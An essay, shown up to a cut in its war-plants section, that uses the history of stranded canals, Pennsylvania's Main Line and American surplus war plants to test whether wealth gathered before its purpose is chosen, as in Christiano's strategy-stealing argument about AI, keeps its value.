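# Stranded assets and obsolete infrastructure as precedents for wealth that AI systems accumulate before people decide its use

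## The question: can wealth be gathered first and given a purpose later?

One proposal in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, is to have AI systems gather resources for people now and let people decide later how to use them. The AI systems would build factories, earn money and protect what they earned while people took their time with the harder question of what they want from the long-run future.

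The proposal assumes that wealth built up before anyone has chosen its purpose will still be worth having once they choose. Economic history offers some evidence on this, because people have often built large stocks of capital for a purpose that later disappeared. In some cases, economists have measured how much the owners got back.

### The argument for gathering first

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI, meaning one with goals people do not share, controls the other 1%. He divides the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, all hundred parties are in the same position. Each can then expect a hundredth of the influence over the future, so people together should keep 99% of it.

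Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor, who proved a version of it in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's game, each player picks an action and receives a share of a prize, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares. The result may also depend on a fact about the world that nobody knows in advance. Taylor showed that a coalition can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the prize on average, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be, if it knows its opponents' strategy and has at least (k − 1)/k of the players. Here k is any whole number above 1.

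In the proof, the coalition forms k − 1 groups, each as large as the opposing side, and any players left over can play however they like. Each group picks its moves by the same random procedure as the opponents, independently of the other groups. Because the rules are the same for all players, each group can expect the same share as the opponents. There are then k equal parties, so the opponents can expect at most 1/k and the coalition can expect the rest, which is at least 99% when k = 100.

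The coalition gets at best a share proportional to its size, and sometimes less. A commenter under the post pointed out that in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds cannot get more than half. A coalition without a majority has no useful guarantee. Taylor also saw that copying a rival would be difficult in practice, because the best way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances. People would have to copy the rival's method for turning its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone would work out that method from what the rival does.

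Christiano made the argument an explicit premise, which he called the strategy-stealing assumption ("stealing" means copying). He assumes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of *flexible influence*, meaning resources and power whose use people can decide later. He wants the influence to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. In the discussion under the post, he gave "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want" as the kind of instruction he has in mind. Telling the AI to start a car company would be far too specific.

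Wei Dai, a critic of the assumption, replied that people were conflating two claims: that people can capture a similar amount of flexible influence, and that they would then end up with an acceptable future. The first could be true without the second. The argument remains unsettled. Christiano himself lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and Dai, in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, objects that the theory needs a fixed total to divide, which technological races do not provide.

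Taylor describes a problem that bears on stranded capital in an earlier post, *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf doesn't always require good priors*. Suppose the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years and nobody knows which. Some solar panels absorb green light and others blue. An AI buying panels for a user who has not made up their mind cannot simply buy "power", because each type of panel provides power in only one of the two futures. Taylor's answer is to buy the two types in the same proportions as everyone else. If 60% of the panels that everyone buys absorb green light, the AI puts 60% of the user's panel budget into green and 40% into blue. Whichever colour the sun turns, the user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy as before.

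Copying the crowd protects only the user's position relative to others. If the sun turns blue, the green panels become scrap, and the user has the same percentage of a much smaller output. Taylor's theorem does not cover this loss either, because shares in the game add up to one however little the prize is worth, so a group could keep 99% of the world's wealth and find that most of it was the wrong kind.

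### Stranded assets, and how to measure what is left

Investors and economists call wealth of the wrong kind "stranded". *Stranded Assets in Agriculture* (Caldecott, Howarth and McSharry, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Smith School, defined stranded assets as environmentally unsustainable assets that suffer from "unanticipated or premature write-offs, downward revaluations or are converted to liabilities". Ben Caldecott's *Introduction to Special Issue*, which opens a set of papers on the subject, later reworded this slightly and dropped the restriction to environmentally unsustainable assets. It is the most widely used definition in the literature, and it had to be broad because accountants, regulators and energy economists each had their own term. The International Energy Agency, for instance, counts investments as stranded if they stop earning an economic return before the end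 of the life investors assumed.

A *stranded asset* is one that loses much of its value earlier than its owners expected, or turns into a liability. A petrol station is stranded if its customers disappear and digging up its leaking tanks would cost more than the land would sell for, which makes its value negative. A car that wears out after fifteen years is not stranded, because its owner expected it to.

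*Convertibility* is how far a stock of wealth can serve a use other than the one it was built for, and at what loss. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) describes the economics department of the University of California at Riverside, which occupied a former motel with a swimming pool and a bathroom with a shower in every office. The building worked for the university, but the features that had once earned money from lodgers did little for teaching or research, so their value was lost. *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (Klein, 2007) recounts a similar, older idea from the economists Armen Alchian and Susan Woodward, who called an asset "plastic" when its user could choose among a wide range of uses. Convertibility differs in that it also includes the cost of switching from one use to another.

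*Asset Specificity* (Snyder, 2024) measures an asset's *specificity* by the value it loses when it moves to its next best use. Its example is the iPhone's connector plug, which did not fit Android phones. An asset can be highly specific and still easy to sell. A school textbook resells every summer at a decent price because next year's pupils need it, but it loses almost all its value once the school changes its syllabus. A busy second-hand market may therefore show only that other people want the asset for the same purpose.

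Two more terms are needed to measure the loss. *Replacement cost* is what it would cost today to buy an equivalent asset of the same age and condition. For a ten-year-old bicycle, it is the price of a similar bicycle that is also ten years old. The *recovery rate* is the price an asset fetches when sold for another use, divided by its replacement cost. If the bicycle would cost $200 to replace and its owner sells it as a garden ornament for $50, the recovery rate is 25%.

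The recovery rate for business equipment is usually low. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected estimates from American firms that went through Chapter 11 bankruptcy between 2000 and 2018. Such firms keep operating, but they must legally report what their assets would bring if they closed. In the average industry, plant and equipment would bring 35% of its depreciated book value, which Kermani and Ma use to measure replacement cost. The figure ranges from over 60% in transportation services to under 10% in personal services. Assets recover less of their value when they are hard to move, built to order or quick to wear out, and these three traits account for nearly 40% of the differences between industries. The estimates imply a recovery rate of around 100% for an asset with none of these traits.

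The 35% figure probably overstates how much value the equipment would keep if it were put to a different use, since some of the likely buyers are in the same trade and would use it the same way. The figure also covers only physical assets. Kermani and Ma report comparable rates for intangible assets such as software and patents, but *Intangible Asset Specificity* (Payne-Mann and Sloan, 2026) attributes those high rates to a mismatch in the calculation, in which the sale value includes assets that the book value omits because they never appeared on the balance sheet. How well wealth in the form of knowledge keeps its value is therefore much less certain.

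The last term is *notice*, the time between learning that a use will end and the end itself. A tenant given a week's notice has fewer flats to choose from than one given six months. Caldecott and colleagues make the same point about farming, where fast-moving risks such as new regulation are harder to manage than slow ones such as climate change.

### A better means, or a different end

Capital can lose its use because a better tool arrives or because people no longer want what it produces. Economists often list these causes side by side. Ramey and Shapiro begin with changes in technology, demand and input prices, and Caldecott's list of environmental risks has separate entries for technological change, government regulation and social norms. The distinction matters more for the AI proposal than for most investors.

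In a *technology change*, the purpose stays the same but a better means of serving it appears. Word processors displaced typewriters, but people still wanted typed letters, and an old typewriter could still produce one. In a *goal change*, people stop wanting what the asset produces or decide not to allow it. A cigarette vending machine in a country that bans such machines still works as well as it ever did, and nobody has invented a better one.

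Goal change is likely to reduce resale values more, because it removes the buyers who would have paid most. A failed firm's competitors can use its machines if the industry is healthy, but if nobody wants the industry's product, they are selling their machines too. Kermani and Ma find a mild form of this, with recovery rates about 1.5 percentage points lower when an industry's sales growth is 10 points lower. The effect is small, but it comes from ordinary good and bad years and may be a poor guide to an industry whose product nobody wants anymore.

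Goal change is also closer to what the AI proposal involves. A capable AI might foresee many technical changes, and would probably bring about some of them itself, but it cannot look up a decision that people have not made yet. The reason for keeping influence flexible is that people may conclude, after long thought, that they want something quite unlike what they would have asked for first.

The comparison has a weakness that favours the proposal. Most owners of stranded assets believed they knew what the assets were for, whereas an AI gathering flexible influence would know from the outset that the purpose was open and could choose what to build accordingly. Firms sometimes do this on a small scale. At one car assembly plant, Ramey and Shapiro heard that the company had paid an extra 10 or 15 percent for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. They add that even such tools will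 normally lose some value when the owner has to switch. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal doesn't need to spend anything extra on flexibility. If people have to spend 10 or 15 percent more, the strategy-stealing assumption may survive fairly well, but if they have to spend several times that, the symmetry behind the 99% figure looks much weaker.

### The object, the claim and the wealth of society

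"The asset lost its value" can describe different events, depending on whether one means the physical object, the owner's claim on it or society's total wealth. When a restaurant goes bankrupt, its owner may lose everything, but the ovens still work. Someone else buys them cheaply and opens another restaurant, gaining part of what the first owner lost.

How much value survives also depends on whether the assets stay together. In Kermani and Ma's data, even the median firm in Chapter 11 was worth about twice as much in operation as its assets would have brought if sold separately. A working factory includes staff, suppliers and routines as well as machines. Kermani and Ma don't use lenders' losses to measure what a firm's assets are worth, because those losses also depend on how the firm borrowed and how much the bankruptcy cost.

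A claim can also outlive the object. If a government bans cigarette machines and compensates their owners in full, the machines are scrapped but the owners lose nothing, because taxpayers cover the cost. And society can grow richer even as both the object and the claim disappear. The economist Joseph Schumpeter called this "creative destruction", and Caldecott stresses that it creates value as well as destroying it. For example, typewriter makers lost their market, but most people who write for a living were better off.

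A single saver who holds money or shares stays flexible, because they can sell the shares to someone else in an afternoon and spend the money on a new purpose. A whole society cannot do this, because selling shares only changes who owns them, and the factories behind them still have to switch to making something else. In Christiano's example, people hold 99% of everything, so they have hardly anyone to sell to.

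Six historical cases test these ideas under different conditions. Railways took the canals' traffic in Britain and Pennsylvania. American war plants lost their purpose in 1945, and aerospace factories lost much of theirs when the Cold War ended. East German industry lost the economic system it was built for in 1990. Climate policy threatens reserves of coal, oil and gas that their owners expected to sell. Norway's oil fund differs from the other five because the Norwegians set money aside before deciding what to spend it on. A fair comparison needs the same facts about each case: what people built, what changed, how much of the value anyone recovered, and who got it.

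## Canals after the railways, in Britain and Pennsylvania

The canals are close to a pure case of infrastructure made obsolete by new technology. People still wanted coal, grain and cotton moved after the railways arrived, but the railways moved them faster. Britain's canal age began in the 1760s, when the Duke of Bridgewater built a canal from his coal mines to Manchester. Other companies followed, each with its own Act of Parliament. *Attitudes to Investment Risk Amongst West Midland Canal and Railway Company Investors* (Hudson, 2001) puts the total invested by the 1830s at about £20 million. The network eventually grew to more than 4,000 miles.

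### What happened to a Loughborough share

The Loughborough canal in Leicestershire was only nine miles long, but it joined several other canals and charged tolls on much of the traffic between them. Its owners had paid in £142.85 for each of its 70 shares. Bryan Taylor, in *The Loughborough Canal and the Greatest 70 Shares in History*, reports that a share reached £5,000 in 1824 and paid a dividend of £200 that year, more than the original investment. In the 1860s a share traded at £210, about 96% below the 1824 price, and paid £20.

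The 1824 figures have good support. Edwin Pratt's *British Canals* (1906) reprints a table from the *Gentleman's Magazine* of December 1824 that gives a price of £4,600 and a dividend of £197. The 1860s figures are less secure because they come only from Bryan Taylor, who works for a company that sells historical market data. Even if the true 1860s price was double his figure, the price fell by more than 90%.

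Some of the fall had nothing to do with railways. Share prices in general crashed in 1825 after a speculative boom. *Rule Britannia! British Stock Market Returns, 1825–1870* (Acheson, Hickson and colleagues, 2009) presents a monthly index of the London market that starts in March 1825 and falls by about 14% by the end of 1826. Unless the Loughborough did far worse than the market, the crash explains only a small part of the loss. Buyers also became less willing to pay for canal income, paying 25 times the yearly dividend in 1824 but only about ten times in the 1860s. Even at 25 times the dividend, the share would have sold for £500 in the 1860s, 90% below the peak, so most of the loss came from the shrinking dividend.

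In May 1836 a member of Parliament told the House of Commons that a Loughborough share was selling for about £1,250 and paying £90 or £100. So about three-quarters of the fall had already happened, although the canal's most direct railway competitor, the Midland Counties, did not begin competing with it until 1840.

Coal explains much of this. Nottinghamshire's collieries sent coal to Leicester by water. In 1832 Leicestershire's collieries opened a railway into the town and undercut them. The Nottinghamshire owners asked the canal companies for lower tolls, and Pratt writes that the companies, attached to their large dividends, offered too little. That autumn the coal owners met in a village inn and decided to build a railway, which became the Midland Counties. Anyone buying a canal share in 1836 could foresee the competition. Shares fall when buyers expect a loss, which may be years before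 the traffic leaves.

People who bought near the peak price lost the most. Even at £210, a share was worth more than the £142.85 paid in, and the early owners had recovered their money many times over through dividends. The dividend was £110 in 1818 and £200 in 1824. If it never fell below £110 in between, those seven years alone returned at least £860 a share, six times the amount paid in.

The 96% fall in the share price is also a poor measure of how much useful capital disappeared. The canal had cost £9,200 to build. At £5,000 a share the company was worth £350,000, and at £210 it was worth £14,700. Most of the £350,000 came from the canal being the only cheap way to move heavy goods, and its customers paid for that in tolls. Joseph Sandars, who was campaigning for a railway between Liverpool and Manchester, claimed in 1825 that the monopoly on that route cost the public £100,000 a year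 in excess charges. He may have exaggerated the amount, but the monopoly fairly clearly raised charges. When competition forced tolls down, traders gained much of what shareholders lost.

The early profits may also have been somewhat smaller than they looked. Arnold and McCartney (2011), in *'Veritable gold mines before the arrival of railway competition'*, estimated rates of return for a set of major English canals and found that the companies' accounts understated how much capital shareholders had put in. Dividends as a percentage of recorded capital were therefore an unreliable guide to what the owners earned. If a company records £100 of capital when its owners contributed £200, a £20 dividend looks like a 20% return but is actually 10%.

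The Loughborough was also an extreme case. In the table of December 1824, a share in the Kennet and Avon canal paid £1 and cost £29. The *Quarterly Review* wrote three months later that a large proportion of canals barely paid 1%, and many paid nothing. Promoters had built a good number of these during a mania in the early 1790s, in places with few goods to carry. Those canals had failed before the railways arrived, so the railways did not cause their losses.

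### How a canal loses money while carrying more

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened in September 1830. Goods that had taken 36 hours by water now arrived in about five. Canals also froze in winter and ran short of water in summer, sometimes for weeks, while railways needed little water except to make steam.

Railways first took the traffic for which speed mattered most: passengers, parcels and perishable food. This did canals little harm, since most of the passengers came from stagecoaches. Freight followed, partly because fast delivery let shops and factories keep less in stock. Pratt describes grocers along the Kennet and Avon who had once ordered 30 tons of sugar at a time by boat. By 1906 they ordered small amounts as needed, by post or telephone, and most of it came by train. The railway had changed what customers wanted from a carrier, and a canal boat was poorly suited to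 small orders even if it was cheaper.

Canal companies responded by cutting their tolls, usually by 30% to 50%, according to Tring Local History Museum's *The Railway Onslaught*. Tonnage often rose as a result, but revenue fell. After a 30% cut, a canal had to carry 43% more to earn the same money, and after a 50% cut it had to carry twice as much. Few could find that much new traffic while competing with a railway. Companies saved money by dismissing staff, selling property and spending less on upkeep, which left their canals in worse condition and less able to compete.

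Railways could also afford to charge very little for freight because, unlike the canals, they had a second income from passengers. A parliamentary committee reported in 1846 that some were using their passenger profits to carry goods at a loss and draw traffic off the canals.

Canals could have competed better with the railways if they had worked as a network. Each company had built for local needs, so locks differed in length, width and depth. The Grand Junction, the main canal from London towards the Midlands, could take boats more than 14 feet wide, but the locks on the canals joining it at its northern end admitted boats only 7 feet wide. Long-distance cargo therefore had to travel in narrow boats, which carried about 25 tons each. Three people could move 50 tons in a pair of these boats, while a train crew of three could move 500. Some journeys were impossible even in a narrow boat.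 A boat going from London to Leeds would eventually reach locks that were 10 feet too short for it, though they were wide enough to fit two side by side.

The canal companies' charges, like their locks, were badly matched. A long route usually crossed four to ten companies' canals, and the boat owner had to deal with each company. Some charged an extra "compensation toll" on boats arriving from a rival's canal. The Oxford canal charged 2s 9d a ton on coal at one junction and collected about £250,000 from this toll over twenty years. The railways had mostly settled on one gauge, and in the 1840s they set up a clearing house to divide the revenue from through journeys, so a customer could pay once.

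No canal company could solve this alone. Widening its own locks would bring little new traffic if the next canal stayed narrow, and investors preferred railways. In France, Belgium and Germany the state paid to modernise the waterways and regulated the charges of both canals and railways, while Britain left the matter to the companies. Part of the loss therefore came from the canals' divided ownership, and a different arrangement might have prevented some of it. The canals carried more freight than the railways in the 1840s, but about a tenth of the total at the end of the century. Their tonnage had hardly changed, and nearly all the growth in freight had gone to the railways.

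### A failure and a survivor

The Kennet and Avon Canal linked Bristol with Reading on the Thames, and so with London. The full route opened in 1810 and cost about £1 million. Its dividends were never high. Tring Local History Museum gives the highest as 3¾%, while Pratt quotes the general manager of the Great Western Railway as saying the canal had once paid 5%.

The Great Western opened its line between London and Bristol in 1841 and took most of the trade, although the canal cut its tolls. By 1851 the canal's owners were threatening to build a competing railway, and in 1852 the Great Western took over the canal in return for a fixed annual payment. The canal's tonnage fell by 42%, from 360,610 in 1848 to 210,567 in 1868. Its receipts fell by 87% between 1848 and 1878, and it made no profit after 1876. By 1905 it was losing about £4,000 a year. The Great Western's accounts then showed £209,510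 of capital spent on the canal, about a fifth of what the canal had cost to build. This figure is capital spending rather than a sale price, but it is consistent with the museum's statement that the railway got the canal for a fraction of its construction cost.

The canal's route and its customers made it hard to save. At Devizes boats had to climb 29 locks in little more than two miles, which took about three hours, and the journey there from Bristol took at least two days. Much of the canal's traffic had been coal from Somerset, which the railways could distribute more easily. Railway sidings also ran right into the stone quarries near Bath, whereas a quarry using the canal had to keep horses to haul the blocks to the water, and then often pay for another transfer at the far end. This made the canal less convenient even for building stone, which seems an ideal cargo for a boat because the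 blocks averaged 5 tons and nobody needed them in a hurry.

The Bridgewater canal competed with the first intercity railway and prospered. It cut its tolls and built new docks and warehouses. In 1844 it bought the Mersey and Irwell Navigation, a waterway it had long competed with, and it later made a trading agreement with the railway. It remained profitable until the Manchester Ship Canal Company acquired it in 1885, and it carried coal until the 1970s.

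The Bridgewater was helped by its location as well as by good management. It had Manchester's factories at one end and docks with access to Liverpool at the other, so many customers could load and unload without a cart. It had also been charging far more than it needed to, so it could halve its prices and still stay in business. Sandars complained that the Duke's trustees had raised the toll between Liverpool and Manchester from the legal 2s 6d a ton to 5s 2d by adding other charges.

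Some river navigations did even better, because rivers have a reliable water supply and are easier to widen and deepen. The Aire and Calder in Yorkshire lost about a third of its trade in the 1840s. It then lengthened its locks, bought steam tugs and developed trains of floating compartments with which four men could move 800 tons of coal. At the docks, a hoist lifted each compartment and tipped its coal into a ship. The compartments carried 1.56 million tons in 1913 and stayed in use until 1986. But the company was reinvesting in the same purpose, and this paid off because the coalfield was next to the water. Traffic fell when the coal industry declined.

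### Did the railways strangle the canals?

By 1865 railway companies controlled about a third of the canal mileage in England and Scotland. Many people concluded that the companies had bought the canals to close them. A witness told a parliamentary inquiry in 1883 that the railways had chosen their 1,717 miles "so adroitly" that they could strangle all inland water traffic. If the railways deliberately put the canals out of use, they wasted useful capital because they preferred it idle, but if trade had moved elsewhere, the canals had simply lost most of their value.

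Pratt called it a fiction that the railways had strangled the canals. He argued that canal companies had often forced railway promoters to buy them out by opposing railway bills in Parliament. His best evidence is the London coal trade. Independent companies owned all of the waterways between London and the Midland coalfields, so no railway could obstruct them. These waterways carried 33,000 tons of coal to London in 1852 and 7,900 tons in 1882. Over the same thirty years, the amount arriving by rail rose from 317,000 tons to more than 6.5 million.

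These numbers came from a former railway manager, who called 1852 a year in which railways hardly competed with canals for coal. By his own figures, railways were already carrying almost ten times as much, which makes the canals look even weaker. Other independent waterways also declined. The engineer of the Grand Junction said in 1905 that its through traffic had halved in fifty years despite generous spending on maintenance and improvements. Two independent canals near the railway-owned Kennet and Avon had carried the same Somerset coal. By 1906 the company that owned one had abandoned it and the other was practically derelict, while the Kennet and Avon was still in good repair.

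The case against the railways is stronger on particular routes. A railway could make a whole route expensive by controlling a short section of it. For iron goods going by canal from South Staffordshire to London, the 10 miles under railway control cost 1s 6d a ton and the other 146 miles cost 3s, so the railway's section cost about seven times as much per mile. At the independent canals' rate, the whole journey would have cost over a quarter less. Canal companies in the same position had done this to one another for years, as the committee of 1846 complained. A Royal Commission on canals concluded in 1909 that the cases in which a railway had an interest in promoting traffic on its own canals were "exceptions to the rule".

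Pratt wrote to defend the railways against a campaign to revive the canals with public money, so he had reason to play down such cases. Even so, railway ownership does not easily explain the decline of the independent canals. It probably sped up the decline on some routes, especially where canals still had customers along their banks, but most of the traffic would have left anyway.

### What the owners got back

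Many canal shareholders did best by selling to a railway. The London and Birmingham Railway promised to top up the Birmingham canal's income whenever it was too low to pay a dividend of £4 a share. Another railway leased the Shropshire Union canals permanently, at a rent tied to the railway's own dividend. Under agreements like these, a canal's former owners would still receive an income if the canal lost its traffic, at the expense of the railway's shareholders. The canal companies were partly selling their power to cause trouble in Parliament. These deals recovered value for the owners without converting the canals to another use.

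Real conversion was rarer. Some canals followed routes that railway builders wanted, and as early as 1825 the owners of unprofitable canals were offering them their level beds. Where no railway builder wanted the land, a canal was hard to sell for any purpose. The Basingstoke canal in southern England had cost between £150,000 and £200,000 to build. In October 1904 an auctioneer in London offered all 37 miles of it, with 366 acres of land and water. He suggested that the buyer might turn it into a track for motor cars, but admitted that this would require an Act of Parliament, because the existing Act defined the property as a canal. He asked for £50,000 and gradually lowered the price to £20,000, but nobody bid.

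Even £20,000 would have been at most 13% of the canal's original cost. That percentage understates the recovery rate, because an equally old and neglected canal would have cost less than a new one. But an asset that attracts no offers at such a price has very little value in any other use. The law reduced the canal's value further by limiting what a buyer could do with it.

Shareholders who saw the danger early could do better by selling their shares. In March 1825 the *Quarterly Review* advised the owners of weak canals to move their money into railways, five years before the Liverpool and Manchester Railway opened and about fifteen years before most of the canal network was under pressure. However, selling passed the loss to whoever bought the shares.

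Comparing canals with the rest of the stock market shows how expensive it was to stay invested in them. In 1825 canals made up 50.65% of the value of Acheson and colleagues' share index, which left out the Bank of England and the East India Company. By 1870 they made up 0.44%. This drop exaggerates the canals' decline, because the market had grown enormously and many canals had left it when railways took them over. Judging from the percentages, the index contained 47 canal securities in 1825 and two in 1870.

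The market as a whole did very well, even as what had been its largest industry declined. An investor who spread £100 across all the companies in the index in March 1825, in proportion to their value, and reinvested the dividends would have had £5,144 by the end of 1870. That is about 9% a year, before any correction for companies that disappeared from the records. Someone who put £100 into Loughborough shares at the 1824 peak and also reinvested the dividends would have ended the period with roughly £100, assuming that price and dividend moved smoothly between the known dates.

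The 9% may overstate what investors could normally expect. *Before the Cult of Equity* (Campbell, Grossman and Turner, 2019) uses a larger set of British shares and finds an average return of about 5% a year between 1829 and 1929. At that rate, £100 would have become about £930 over the same 46 years. This estimate makes the gap between the canal and the market smaller, but it is still large.

### Pennsylvania's canal, built with the warning in hand

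Britain's canal builders could not have known about steam railways in the 1770s, but Pennsylvania's could have known about them by the 1820s. New York completed the Erie Canal in 1825, and Philadelphia's merchants feared that it would draw the trade of the American interior away from them. That year a society in Philadelphia sent the architect William Strickland to Britain to study canals and railways. His reports favoured railways, but the state began digging a canal in July 1826.

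Pennsylvania's Main Line of Public Works, a mix of railways and canals, reached Pittsburgh in 1834. Travellers from Philadelphia took a railway to the Susquehanna river, then a canal to the foot of the Allegheny mountains. A second railway carried them over the mountains on ten steep inclines, where stationary engines pulled the cars up by rope or chain, and a second canal took them on to Pittsburgh. Changing between rail and water made the route slower and more expensive than the Erie Canal, which ran by water all the way.

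The state borrowed to pay for the work. The Main Line cost well over $10 million, and politicians from other parts of the state demanded canals for their own areas in return for their votes. By the early 1840s Pennsylvania owed about $40 million, most of it for public works. The tolls did not cover the interest, and in 1842 the state stopped paying it in cash. It resumed cash payments in 1845, after raising taxes.

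Meanwhile a private company, the Pennsylvania Railroad, built its own line across the mountains. In 1857 it bought the Main Line from the state for $7.5 million, at most three-quarters of what the works had cost. The company mainly wanted the valuable part, the railway out of Philadelphia, which became the eastern end of its own main line and still carries trains. It closed the mountain railway within months because it already had a better one. It let the western canal fall out of use in the 1860s and kept some of the eastern canals going for a few decades longer. The purchase also removed a competitor, so the price reflects more than the usefulness of the works.

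Most of the surviving value was therefore in the part the state had built with the newer technology. The sale did little for taxpayers. Pennsylvania's bonds mostly paid 5%, so a debt of $40 million cost about $2 million a year in interest. Using the whole sale price to repay debt would have saved $375,000 of that. Taxpayers kept paying the rest for decades, though the state no longer owned the canals and they were closing one after another.

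Who bore the losses depended largely on how the canals had been financed. When a British canal failed, its shareholders lost their dividends and the value of their shares but owed nothing more, and many had already been repaid. Pennsylvania had borrowed the money, so the state still owed its lenders the same amount after its canals lost their traffic.

### Pleasure boats and drinking water

Many British canals now serve purposes their builders never planned. The Loughborough canal passed to the Grand Union Canal Company under an Act of 1931 and then to the state under the Transport Act of 1947, according to The National Archives' *Loughborough Navigation Company*. It now hosts a yearly boat festival. Volunteers and local councils have reopened 32 miles of the Basingstoke Canal. The Kennet and Avon was mostly impassable by 1950, but volunteers restored it with help from lottery grants, and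 holiday boats now use it.

Some of the canals' old defects matter less for leisure. Holidaymakers pay for a slow journey through quiet country, and narrow locks do no harm when nobody is carrying 50 tons of coal. But visitors' spending rarely covers a canal's costs. The River Wey in Surrey is one of the few restored or surviving waterways that support themselves, and most others depend on public money and unpaid work.

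A second new use would make the canals part of the water supply. The Grand Union Canal Transfer would move up to 115 million litres of water a day from the Midlands towards Luton, north of London, mainly along existing canals. Two water companies, Severn Trent and Affinity, are developing it with the Canal & River Trust, the charity that looks after most of the waterways. The water would come from a sewage treatment works near Birmingham, after further cleaning, and a new plant at the southern end would treat it again for drinking. In late 2026 the transfer was still a plan.

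At full capacity, the canals would carry as much water by weight in just over three days as the Kennet and Avon carried in cargo in all of 1848. The scheme would use the canals' least specialised feature, a continuous channel that holds water across a crowded country. The locks would be obstacles, and pumps and pipes would have to move the water around them. The channel is valuable because digging a new one today would be expensive, but the planners still have to pay for the pumps, pipes and treatment works.

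The canal itself proved convertible, since it found a new use after 150 years, but the wealth of the people who paid to build it was barely convertible. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a benefit worth £100 that arrives in 150 years is worth about £1.20 today, and no canal shareholder of the 1840s could have sold the prospect of supplying Luton with water.

Society may take a longer view than a shareholder, but it has to include the cost of maintaining a canal in the meantime. Somebody had to keep the channel from leaking, silting up or being built over. The Great Western was losing £4,000 a year on the Kennet and Avon in 1905, and fifty years of losses at that rate would have roughly equalled the company's investment in the canal. The company kept the canal open because the law required it to, and tried to close it in the 1920s. Independent owners had no such duty and could give up much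 sooner. Some canals that might have been useful today were filled in long ago.

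## American war plants after 1945

Unlike the canals, which lost their traffic over decades to a better way of carrying the same goods, America's war plants lost their purpose in August 1945 because the government no longer wanted most of what they made. This goal change was very large and came with almost no notice. Planners who did not know about the atomic bomb had expected a longer war.

The government recorded what the plants cost and then tried to sell them, so they show how much an owner can recover when an asset is no longer needed for its original purpose. Few of the plants were stranded assets in the strict sense, because the government had never expected to need so many bombers and shells in peacetime.

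### Why the government built factories

In 1940 most large American manufacturers did not want to build munitions plants. They had carried spare capacity for ten years, and they remembered that in 1918 the government had cancelled contracts abruptly and paid claims slowly or not at all. Steinmeyer (1969), in *Disposition of Surplus War Property*, describes how officials tried to persuade them. Officials first let firms write off the cost of a new plant against tax over five years, but this helped only firms that expected to make profits. Next they offered to repay the cost in sixty instalments, so that a firm could borrow against the government's promise. Firms disliked this too, because banks counted the loan against their ordinary credit.

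In August 1940 the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lending agency, created the Defense Plant Corporation, which paid for plants and leased them to the firms that would run them. The firms risked no capital, and their military contracts covered the rent. Many leases gave the firm an option to buy the plant after the war. The Army and Navy paid for many other plants directly.

Spending on new industrial plant reached $20.3 billion by the end of the war, according to Garin and Rothbaum's *Was the Arsenal of Democracy an Engine of Mobility?* (2020). The government paid $15.9 billion of it. For comparison, the book value of all American manufacturing capital in 1939 was $39.5 billion. About half of the wartime money went into 301 very large plants. According to *American Affairs*, by 1945 the Defense Plant Corporation alone owned 10% to 12% of the country's industrial capacity, including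 nearly all of its synthetic rubber plants.

Some of the later loss was predictable when the government chose the sites. The military wanted new plants inland and away from established industrial cities, where workers were scarce and bombing would do more damage. Private firms saw little long-term value in enormous plants far from their other operations, which is partly why the government had to pay for them. Builders also worked in a hurry and at wartime prices, so a plant's original cost was a poor guide to its value after the war, even to someone who wanted to make the same product.

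### The sale

The U.S. Congress (1944) passed the Surplus Property Act during the war. The Act listed many aims for the sale, the last of which was to obtain "fair value" for the government. Several short-lived agencies tried to carry out the Act before the War Assets Administration took over in early 1946. The new agency had to sell everything from shoelaces to steel mills, and it kept each item on its books at original cost. Steinmeyer cites a worn-out truck worth $200 that stayed on the books at $3,000.

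By mid-1949 the agency and its predecessors had received property that originally cost $27.2 billion. They sold $15.1 billion of that property for $4.1 billion, or about 28 cents on the dollar. They gave away, scrapped or otherwise disposed of another $10.3 billion. Running the sale cost $1.1 billion, more than a quarter of the proceeds.

Factories did better than this average, at least at first. Those the agency sold in the first three months of 1946 brought 54% of their cost. But buyers took the best plants first, and the agency warned that the rest would be harder to sell. By 1948 it was hiring auctioneers. One of them got $611,000 for a Texas plant that had cost $2 million, which the agency considered a good result.

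### Pipelines, a steelworks, a bomber factory and shell-loading plants

| Plant | Original cost | Sale price | Price as share of cost | Main use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines | $145.8 million | $143.1 million | 98% | Natural gas |
| Geneva Steel, Utah | $200.6 million | $40 million, plus about $7 million for inventory | 20% | Civilian steel |
| Willow Run bomber factory, Michigan | About $100 million | $15.1 million | About 15% | Cars |
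| Shell-loading plant bought by Texas A&M | $20 million | $2 million | 10% | College property |
| Shell-loading plant given to Iowa State | $31 million | Nothing | 0% | College property |

The Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines carried oil from Texas to the Philadelphia and New York areas. The government built them because German submarines and the demands of the war had left too few tankers to supply the East Coast. Once tankers became available again, the oil industry wanted the pipelines shut down. They could carry almost 40% of the East's prewar oil supply, TIME reported, and the industry feared that prices would fall.

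In 1946 the government invited bids on the condition that the buyer use the pipelines only for oil. The highest bid with adequate financing was $66 million, according to Steinmeyer, although TIME's *Big Inch Big Blunder* reported that officials had favoured one of $110 million. Robert Littlejohn, who ran the War Assets Administration, rejected all sixteen bids, removed the condition and invited new ones. In February 1947 a new company, Texas Eastern, won with a bid of $143.1 million. TIME's *Surplus Property a Deal for the Inches* reported that this was only $2.7 million less than the lines had cost.

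Permission to carry gas therefore seems to have added between $33 million and $77 million to the price within a few months, though a coal strike that winter may also have made bidders keener to supply fuel to the East. Either way, the pipelines were worth more carrying gas than in the use they were built for, because they connected Texas, which had plenty of gas, to cities that needed fuel. During the strike, another company had sent gas through them simply by pumping it in at one end and letting it drift north.

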